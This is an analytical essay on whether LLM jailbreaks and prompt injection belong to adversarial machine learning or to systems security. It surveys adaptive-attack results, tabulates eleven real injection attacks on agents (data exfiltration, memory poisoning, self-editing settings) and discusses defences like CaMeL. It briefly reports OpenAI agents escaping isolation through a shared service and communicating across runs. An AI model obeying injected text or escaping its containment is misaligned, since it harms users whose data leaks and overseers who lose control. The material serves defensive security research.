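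Pixel values vary almost continuously. An attacker who knows the model's weights can therefore calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, and change each one in the direction that increases the loss. According to Rando and colleagues, automated attacks of this kind did better than people and consistently found the worst cases.

The formula also leads to a defence, adversarial training. The developer looks for weights θ that make the attacker's best result as small as possible on average:

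min over θ of the average of [max L(f_θ(x + d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e].

The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Vassilev and colleagues list this as one of three types of defence that have proved resilient, although it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

### The same problem in text

Now suppose someone wants an LLM to produce a particular output t. The prompt already contains some text p, and the attacker can add a string s of k tokens. The problem becomes

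max log P(t | p, s), over all s in V^k,

where V is the model's vocabulary and P(t | p, s) is the probability that the model writes t after reading p and s. Because the model writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of each token in t, given everything before it. The attacker is again changing an input to make a number as large as possible.

Adversarial inputs are harder to find in text than in images because tokens have no values in between. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but nothing lies halfway between "send" and "invoice". Gradients, the calculated directions that guide the search so well in images, are therefore a much poorer guide in text, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. The number of possible inputs does not explain the difference, because even a small image has more possible versions than a short string.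 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 50,000^20 possible strings, or about 10^94. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about 10^3,780 versions of it.

There is also no agreed way to measure whether a change to a text is small. One extra word turns "send Bob the price list" into "never send Bob the price list", while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the word was drawn with typed characters. They consider the two prompts identical in meaning.

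Researchers who study jailbreaks mostly drop the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. They can do this because the model should refuse to help with a fraud however the user asks. But without a limit, they lose a common scale for comparing attacks, and it becomes unclear what counts as an attack. If a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but as Rando and colleagues point out, this reveals no meaningful weakness.

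Finally, a prompt has no single correct label. Alice's assistant could answer Bob's question about his delivery in many acceptable ways, and it could also fail in many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the target output t in advance, and they have often chosen an opening phrase that suggests the model is about to comply. But a model can begin with that phrase and then write nothing useful, so eliciting it is only a rough sign of a successful jailbreak.

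### What the NIST taxonomy has in common

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on LLMs as adversarial machine learning. One part of their 2025 taxonomy covers predictive AI, such as spam filters and image classifiers, and another covers generative AI, including LLMs. In both parts, an attacker may try to violate availability, integrity or privacy by poisoning data, tampering with a model or extracting information about it.

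The predictive part also covers evasion, the attack in the classic formula. The generative part instead covers direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. It adds a fourth aim, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

The shared aims are weak evidence that LLM security belongs to adversarial machine learning, since they come from computer security and apply to attacks on almost any program. Shared techniques are better evidence. Some researchers use gradients to search for jailbreaks, and Vassilev and colleagues compare these methods to the attacks on classifiers. A jailbreak string found on a model with public weights may also work on a closed model, just as adversarial images can transfer between classifiers.

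Misuse enablement is harder to match with earlier work. An LLM may be able to explain dangerous things that its developer has trained it not to explain, whereas a spam filter has no dangerous abilities that its developer needs to keep from users.

### Testing defences with adaptive attacks

LLM researchers have also inherited the lesson that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to beat a particular defence. People who proposed defences for image classifiers often tested them with relatively weak attacks, and many of these defences looked strong until someone designed an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences.

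*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack that they thought was likely to work. The four kinds of attack were gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which an LLM varied earlier attempts, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

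| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Changes the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model against attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model against attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Trains the model against attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
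| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filters text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Relies on a hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The results often differed very greatly from those of the static tests. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, and the rate was as low as 1% against the first two defences in the table.

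Attacks on the defence MELON show why an attacker's knowledge matters. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the documents and other results that its tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from text in those results rather than from the user. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked. With full knowledge of the defence, the search found text that made the model behave differently in the two runs, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

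These percentages are not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept the test used in each original paper. They also gave their attackers large computing budgets and, for the detectors, feedback on how suspicious each attempt looked. But the results show that the low figures in the original papers depended on weak attackers.

Earlier research on images gave reason to expect this. Image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones, and detectors had the same weaknesses as the classifiers they protected.

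Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. But they conclude that testing LLM defences is closer to computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target, than to research on adversarial images.

Their main reason is that people are still better than algorithms at finding these attacks. On a selection of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Hundreds of people had many chances to succeed, so the comparison is somewhat unequal. But the automated methods are also slow. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens.

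The rule about adaptive attackers is older than machine learning too. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on cryptography for the assumption that an attacker knows how the system works. LLM researchers could therefore have learned the rule from either parent field.

#### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has adopted the rule. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences that examine a model's internal activity, calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims about LLM safety and follows the method of Tramèr and colleagues. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also cites Zhan and colleagues, who broke all eight injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

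Adaptive attacks raise success rates by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, takes the most successful attack against each existing defence and averages the results. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. Against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which performed strongly, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues found. A success rate therefore depends on the attack and the model as well as the defence.

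*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Across more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, each revealed all three secrets they were supposed to keep.

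Only one defence worked, a filter in ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured filters, because a program can search for a secret the developer already knows far more easily than it can recognise an unauthorised discount.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that a defence outside the model still worked after the attacker adapted, with attack success at 2.6%, compared with 4.2% before. These results have not been peer reviewed and come from a sample of three, so they add little evidence. If larger studies confirm them, the most reliable defences against injection may come more from software engineering than from adversarial machine learning.

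### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that LLMs have made the problems of adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are harder to define because there is no limit on the attacker and no correct answer, and this difficulty also affects the defences.

Randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers, labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. For some images, this guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the label. The guarantee depends on measuring the size of a change, so it doesn't extend to a user who can type anything. Rando and colleagues say that nobody can analyse the security of existing LLM defences in such exact terms.

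Evaluation is harder because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often use another LLM as the judge, and it may count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. The judge may also be open to attack. A defence that works much like the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the cases the judge misses. Companies also change closed models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

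Machine unlearning, which removes something a model has learned, shows how a problem can lose its exact definition. Researchers originally wanted to remove the influence of one training record, and could define success as a model indistinguishable from one trained without it. With LLMs, they may want to remove all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology, but no clear line separates the two.

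Some of these difficulties are less serious than they appear. Rando and colleagues consider rigorous backdoor experiments on leading models infeasible because training a model from scratch, which such experiments require, can cost millions of dollars. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch for their poisoning study. Their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the experiment had a clear question and a measurable answer.

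Success is also easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaking. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker often has a specific goal, such as making an agent send an email, and that a researcher can check directly whether the attack achieved it. In Bob's case, the attack worked if he received the price list.

A problem can become harder and still belong to the same field. Rando and colleagues, writing about the future of adversarial machine learning, include jailbreaks and injections in it. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. The two papers are compatible if LLM attacks are the same kind of problem as adversarial images but much harder to study. The greater danger for LLM security is that researchers can't easily compare one defence with the next, so their results may not accumulate.

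#### Differences in how people build and use LLMs

Debar, Laskov and colleagues formed a working group at an earlier Dagstuhl seminar. Their paper, *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), uses ChatGPT as its main example and identifies other differences, in how LLMs are trained and used. LLM developers train on public text, which attackers can read and add to. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so many adapt another company's model without knowing exactly what went into it. An attacker can also use the prompt, or documents supplied with it, to evade the model's safeguards or trigger a backdoor.

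The group concludes that these differences from traditional adversarial machine learning are important. However, most of them concern an attacker's opportunities rather than the type of attack. Poisoning, backdoors and model theft were already part of the older field, and the group doesn't consider ordinary bugs in LLM software new.

Some researchers have also worked on both subjects. Pavel Laskov, a member of the group, co-authored the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues and later helped organise the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on LLM security. In their report on that seminar, Günnemann and colleagues say that existing methods for conventional machine learning are insufficient for LLMs.

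### The missing theory

At the 2025 seminar, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research gave another reason for separating LLM security and privacy from adversarial machine learning. According to his abstract, security and privacy research on traditional machine learning succeeded partly because scientists such as Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant had already developed a theory of learning. He thinks researchers won't reach a similarly rich understanding of LLMs in the foreseeable future.

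The older theory deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct labels. It can show, for instance, how many examples a model needs before its error rate on them reliably predicts its error rate on new examples from the same source. This theory is hard to apply to Alice's assistant because the assistant's model learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, but Alice judges it by how well it handles her email.

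Cherubin is right that this makes LLMs harder to secure, but theory protected the older field less than his argument might suggest. A result about new examples from the same source doesn't cover examples an attacker has chosen to cause errors. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that most defences are used because they seem to work. Cherubin himself includes negative results among the older field's successes, such as the finding that preventing adversarial examples is impossible in some domains.

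Researchers have started to produce negative results about LLMs as well. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania told the same seminar that one type of jailbreak is an inevitable consequence of attention, the mechanism LLMs use to relate tokens to one another. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. If so, some prompt can still trigger a behaviour that safety training has made rarer but not eliminated.

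A developer can learn from these results which defences cannot be complete, but not how much protection a particular defence gives. The lack of such a measure is a problem for LLM security, but it would be stronger evidence of a separate field if adversarial machine learning had solved the same problem for large image classifiers. Randomised smoothing solved only part of it, for small changes to some images.

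### Are the attackers realistic?

Critics of adversarial machine learning have long complained that it studies attackers who don't exist. A criminal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down instead of calculating invisible changes to its pixels. Rando and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues (2018) for the point that small perturbations were a simplified substitute for real threats. *Ares* (2022), a paper on simulating attackers and defenders, mentions a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them, and one remark was that the subject "looks futuristic".

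Evidence from real attacks supports the critics. According to Vassilev and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial image-based phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the page's image. People who tried to deceive the face recognition company ID.me wore masks or held up pictures and videos of others, and one man used wigs.

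In the older field of adversarial machine learning, research on unrealistic attacks can still be good science, as long as nobody presents those attacks as likely to happen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against real attackers as only one reason to study adversarial examples. Another is that they reveal a large gap between people and machines, since a model may beat humans on ordinary images and then fail on changes that would not fool anyone.

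LLM research repeats some of the faults of adversarial machine learning. Gradient methods often produce gibberish, and researchers usually need the model's weights to use them. The test for StruQ measures only whether an attacker can make the model print a fixed phrase, which is harmless by itself. Bob, attacking by email, would also be unlikely to see a detector's confidence score, although some of the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* could.

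But LLM studies have also made the opposite mistake by testing defences with published lists of old prompts, which assumes an attacker who never tries anything new. Real attackers can rewrite a failed message in plain English. Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case the organisers evaluated, even with limited information about the system. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, could also be exploited with readable instructions in an email.

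LLM research is arguably more realistic than the work on invisible changes to images because it sets no limit on what the attacker can enter. This makes the problem harder to express in a formula, but it matches a jailbreaker's situation, since a chatbot's users can type whatever they like. Rando and colleagues discuss this view and agree that showing an attack can be valuable when the harm is clear. They ask researchers to state whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or a scientific question, so that readers can judge it accordingly.

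### An input with several authors

The classic formula in adversarial machine learning has one input, x, and one adversary who changes it. It has no term for who wrote which part of the input, because an image classifier doesn't follow instructions. When Alice uses an LLM assistant, "send the price list to Bob" is a legitimate request if she wrote it and an attack if Bob did.

A researcher can still use the formula for text by letting t be the tool call that sends the price list and s the part of the prompt that Bob controls. This is enough to measure how often Bob's attack works, but the researcher has to know beforehand that Bob isn't allowed to cause that call. Adversarial machine learning offers ways to search for text that causes the call and to train a model to resist such text, but no rules about who may give which orders.

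For this reason, jailbreaks fit the older field better than prompt injections do. Vassilev and colleagues include both because they define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. But they trace many weaknesses in LLM applications to the mixing of instructions and data, which they, like Willison, compare to SQL injection.

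They leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. EchoLeak would fall on both sides of this boundary, because it depended on weaknesses in both the model and the way web pages load images. A better-trained model might have ignored the email, but existing training does not guarantee this. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text and build the application accordingly, for example by using several LLMs with different permissions.

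## How much of it is ordinary computer security?

Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to expect injections to succeed. If they are right, much of the defence has to come from the software around the model. This is a familiar problem in computer security. An operating system runs programs that may contain mistakes or malicious code, and it limits what each one can do, without needing to know which are trustworthy. If the same methods can protect Alice's assistant, prompt injection may need careful engineering more than a new field.

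*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026 and later revised, makes the strongest case for this view. Researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and other organisations wrote it. They propose treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it. By their definition, an action that the software blocks is not a security violation. If Bob's email leads the model to request sending out the price list, and the software refuses, the company's policy has not been violated.

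They see practical advantages in explicit rules. A company can explain each decision by pointing to a rule, and it can check the rules against a specification as well as test them on known attacks. If it forbids one more action, its earlier prohibitions still hold, as long as the enforcement works. A developer who retrains a model to resist one attack can't be sure it will still resist others.

### The principles, applied to Alice's mailbox

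The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. In Alice's case it would include the operating system, the company's rules and a reference monitor, a program that permits or rejects each action the model requests. The model and Bob's email stay outside it. Nothing outside the base should be able to change it, a principle called tamper resistance. If the assistant can edit the list of approved recipients, Bob only has to write an email that gets the assistant to add his address.

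To answer Bob's question about his delivery, the assistant needs only his order record and permission to write to him. Under the principle of least privilege, it would not get access to the price list.

Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request. Bob needs only one unchecked route. For example, the company might check each outgoing email but forget that the assistant can also create forwarding rules, share files or, as in EchoLeak, make a browser load an image from an outside address.

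Secure information flow concerns what happens to data after the assistant has legitimately read it. Suppose Alice asks the assistant for a quote for Bob, which requires reading the price list. The software can label the list "internal", put the same label on anything the assistant derives from it, and block emails that carry the label. But Bob's own price comes from the list, so the rule would block his quote too, and the company has to allow an exception. Security researchers call this kind of controlled exception declassification.

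*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds a principle about people, who can undo the protection the other principles provide. Alice may approve a message without reading it, or an administrator may grant the assistant too much access by mistake.

### Eleven attacks on real products

To support the argument, the paper examines eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on AI products and tools, and names the principles each violated.

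| Attack | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden prompt in a message led Copilot to put disguised private data into a link, which the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A website got this coding agent to open its whole file system to the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Text on a site such as GitHub got the agent to send passwords and keys to an outside server | Least privilege, information flow |
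| ChatGPT memory | A document planted a false memory that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | Injected text got this coding agent to edit its own settings, so that an attacker's commands could run | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script running in the user's browser, which stole the token for the account | Complete mediation, information flow |
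| Terminal DiLLMa | A command-line tool passed on control codes from a model, and the user's terminal carried them out | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page steered this browsing agent into copying personal data to an attacker's website | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor | A ticket in the project tracker Jira got this code editor to leak secret keys | Least privilege, information flow |
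| Claude Code | A prompt hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out in a network look-up | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got an agent to copy a malicious command and paste it into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

Information flow appears in every row, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and each of the others in two. The paper's descriptions of the attacks differ slightly from its table. They add a failure of least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack and failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance for the Cursor attack, but include only information flow for Operator.

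Because the principle covers every case, it doesn't help much to tell the cases apart. Information flow here includes both secrets that leave a system and untrusted text that enters it and acts as an instruction, so almost any successful injection would count. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from Embrace The Red, a security blog that also appears among the paper's affiliations. The attacks show that products had these weaknesses, but not how common each weakness is.

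It is harder to say whether the companies could have followed the principles without making their products useless. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. To find that computer, ping looks up its name on the network, and the attacker got the agent to put the stolen key in the name. Allowing ping without approval was an ordinary mistake in a list of permitted commands. With Copilot, by contrast, nobody can list every safe web address, according to the paper, so checks on links give only partial protection.

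A further objection is that capable agents will escape whatever contains them, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces that escape to familiar errors. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could still make outside requests for the agents, so mediation was incomplete. Agents in separate test runs could also write to this service, which let them communicate with each other. This explanation is convincing, but it was made after the fact. The people who built the isolation presumably knew these security principles too, and the paper accepts that applying them across large shared services is difficult.

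### An agent compared with an operating system

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) take the comparison further in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They study OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, and three similar agents. Users can extend these agents with skills, which are third-party instructions that sometimes come with programs. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the agent's software to the kernel (the core of an operating system), the agent's tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the context window to memory.

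An operating system gives each running program its own memory, which other programs cannot normally read or change. An agent instead puts the results of all its tools into one context window, where the output of one tool can affect how the model uses the next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs. None of the four agents did this.

The researchers tested the agents with sixteen attacks. The attacker could send messages as an accepted contact or supply a malicious skill. Before each attack, they restored a virtual computer to the same starting state. A monitoring program in its kernel recorded whether the forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file, occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

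| What the attacks tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the tools | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protection of the host computer | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Control of outside communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

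IronClaw's developers had made security a main goal, but it also has fewer features, which is partly why four of the attacks did not apply to it. One attack did not apply to Nanobot. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw, blocked most attacks on the host computer but none of those that crossed between users or skills. All four agents let one user obtain another's data, and all four sent messages to people they had no reason to contact.

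Some of the faults had little to do with AI. OpenClaw's security audit searched skills for a risky programming command but recognised it only if its brackets were on the same line. An attacker could get past the audit by putting the brackets on the next line.

The study is good evidence that much of what goes wrong in agents comes from ordinary insecure software. It is weaker evidence that operating-system methods would be enough, because Pirch and colleagues designed their attacks around protections that operating systems have. They also identify a protection that does not transfer well to language models. Modern computers can mark areas of memory as data, so that the processor will not run anything stored there as code, but language models have no reliable equivalent.

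### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that security engineers know how to prevent. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose the company's website lets customers type a name to find their orders, and the program builds its command by joining fixed text to whatever the customer typed:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Bob'

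If someone types Bob' OR '1'='1 instead, the command becomes

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Bob' OR '1'='1'

The quotation mark after "Bob" ends the name, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the customer sees them all.

A prepared statement prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program sends the command with a question mark where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure, which is then fixed. When the name arrives, the database compares it with the customer names in its records and never reads it as SQL, so the attacker's text is just a name that matches nobody. This works for every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of.

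An LLM has no stage at which it fixes the structure of a command before the data arrives. It computes

P(next token | system prompt, Alice's request, Bob's email),

and everything to the right of the bar enters as one sequence of tokens. Any markers around Bob's email are tokens too. A developer can train the model to give less weight to instructions between the markers. That makes an attack less likely to work, but it is a learned tendency, and the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* overcame several defences of this kind.

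In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that he had noticed many security professionals with experience of web applications assuming the two attacks were alike. He considers this dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix, and he thinks there may never be one for prompt injection. He suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy that Hardy described in 1988. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

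His advice is still mostly ordinary security engineering. He recommends setting limits that don't depend on the model and logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. He also endorses a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Alice's assistant could look up Bob's order after reading his email but could not open the price list, because Bob can't open it either.

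David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. Developers were slow to adopt the remedy for SQL injection, but prompt injection has no remedy yet and may never have one.

### CaMeL: old principles around two models

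Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL, a system that tries to restore the separation of commands from data without changing the model. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, a privileged one that plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the delivery date of the order he mentions in his latest email. The privileged model sees her request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program such as this:

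```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
order = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
date = look_up_delivery_date(order)
send_email(recipient="Bob", body=date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It stores Bob's email under the name "email" without showing the text to the privileged model. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number. If the email also says to attach the price list, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that opens the price list and the quarantined model has no tools.

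Bob therefore can't change the order of the steps, known as the control flow, but he can still influence the data. He could mention another customer's order number, and the program would look up that customer's delivery date and send it to him. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the CaMeL paper with finding this type of flaw in his own design. In the paper's example, an attacker changes the address an assistant sends a document to.

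CaMeL deals with it by tagging data. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from a value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the order system tags every delivery date with the customer it belongs to, a policy can stop the assistant from sending the date to anyone else. In doubtful cases, the company can have the assistant ask Alice for approval.

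#### What it guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee precisely. Untrusted data may affect which branch of a plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a new branch, and every tool call must satisfy the policy. The restriction on branches is a version of control-flow integrity, the systems security property that a program can follow only the paths its policy permits. The guarantee doesn't cover whether an answer is true. If Bob's email contains a false statement and Alice asks for a summary, the summary may repeat it.

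The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on its data. A coordinating agent received a request to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. It obtained the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. One database record contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated this text as data but included it in its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated it as a command from its user. The notification agent sent the email as well as the Slack message.

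One proposed remedy sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The method applies much the same idea as a prepared statement in SQL to messages between agents.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found another weakness, in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a plan contains a variable called "rich", which starts as true and changes to false only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as secret. Its value still reveals that the balance is high, and a later line can send an email that depends on it. Researchers on information flow described this type of leak decades ago. The leak is harder for Bob to use because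 he cannot write the plan himself, but the example shows how researchers can use the old discipline to find mistakes in the new systems. Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that it controls information flow.

#### What it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 tests with an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other groups confirm the security but find a much larger loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives results for three parts of AgentDojo with newer models as well as an older one:

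| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful fixed attacks, no defence | Successful fixed attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

The strongest of these models lost about a third of its completed tasks, and the others lost more than half. This fits Peters-Gill and colleagues' finding that their own version of CaMeL reduces performance less with more capable models. But AutoDojo also includes Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, and the fixed attacks succeeded against it only 0.3% of the time. CaMeL would add little protection for that model on this benchmark, though it might add more against attackers who adapt.

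*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attempted attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. That version completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers have an interest in the result, and adapting another group's software can reduce its performance. However, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed, so the checks that protect the data account for part of the drop in completed tasks.

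*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The adapted version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could still show the agent a fake cookie banner or alter pixels so that it misread the screen. The pixel attack got past a defence in which two models checked each other's view. The remaining problem is the one researchers on adversarial images have studied since 2013.

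### Where the old methods stop working

CaMeL would have trouble with Alice's original request, "Reply to Bob with the information he wants." The privileged model has to plan without reading Bob's email, which might ask for a delivery date, an invoice or a refund. It could write a branch for each likely question, but Bob's email would then influence which branch runs, and an unexpected question would have no branch.

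Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, make both objections to plans fixed in advance. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch sales figures from a billing service that has moved to a new address. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and change its plan, while an agent with a fixed plan would fail each time. Xiang and colleagues also say that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so the benchmark probably understates this drawback of CaMeL.

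#### Rules that depend on the task

The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can ask for a fixed set of permissions when someone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose agent, because its user describes each task in ordinary language and the access the task requires may become clear only halfway through.

Xiang and colleagues show the difficulty with a CaMeL policy for sending money. The policy allows a payment only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient is entitled to see all the details. If Alice asks the assistant to pay a bill she received by email, the policy blocks the payment because the recipient's details came from the email. If she asks it to pay Joe back for flowers and the assistant looks up the price online, the policy allows the payment even if a malicious web page has raised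 the amount, because it has no rule about amounts. Tightening the policy to prevent the overpayment to Joe would still leave the bill payment blocked.

Many policies also use words that software cannot check directly. The company may forbid the assistant to share sensitive information, but a reference monitor cannot enforce the rule until someone decides what counts as sensitive. A model could translate the policy into precise rules for each task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* regards this as unsatisfactory unless someone can verify the translation, because the trusted computing base would otherwise include an unreliable model. Verification is difficult because the original policy may have several reasonable meanings.

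#### Text with no reliable origin

A browser loads most scripts from explicit web addresses, so it can apply different rules to scripts from different sites. An agent often can't trace an instruction to its source. If the model reads Bob's email and the price list together and writes a paragraph, the software has no reliable way to determine which source influenced which words.

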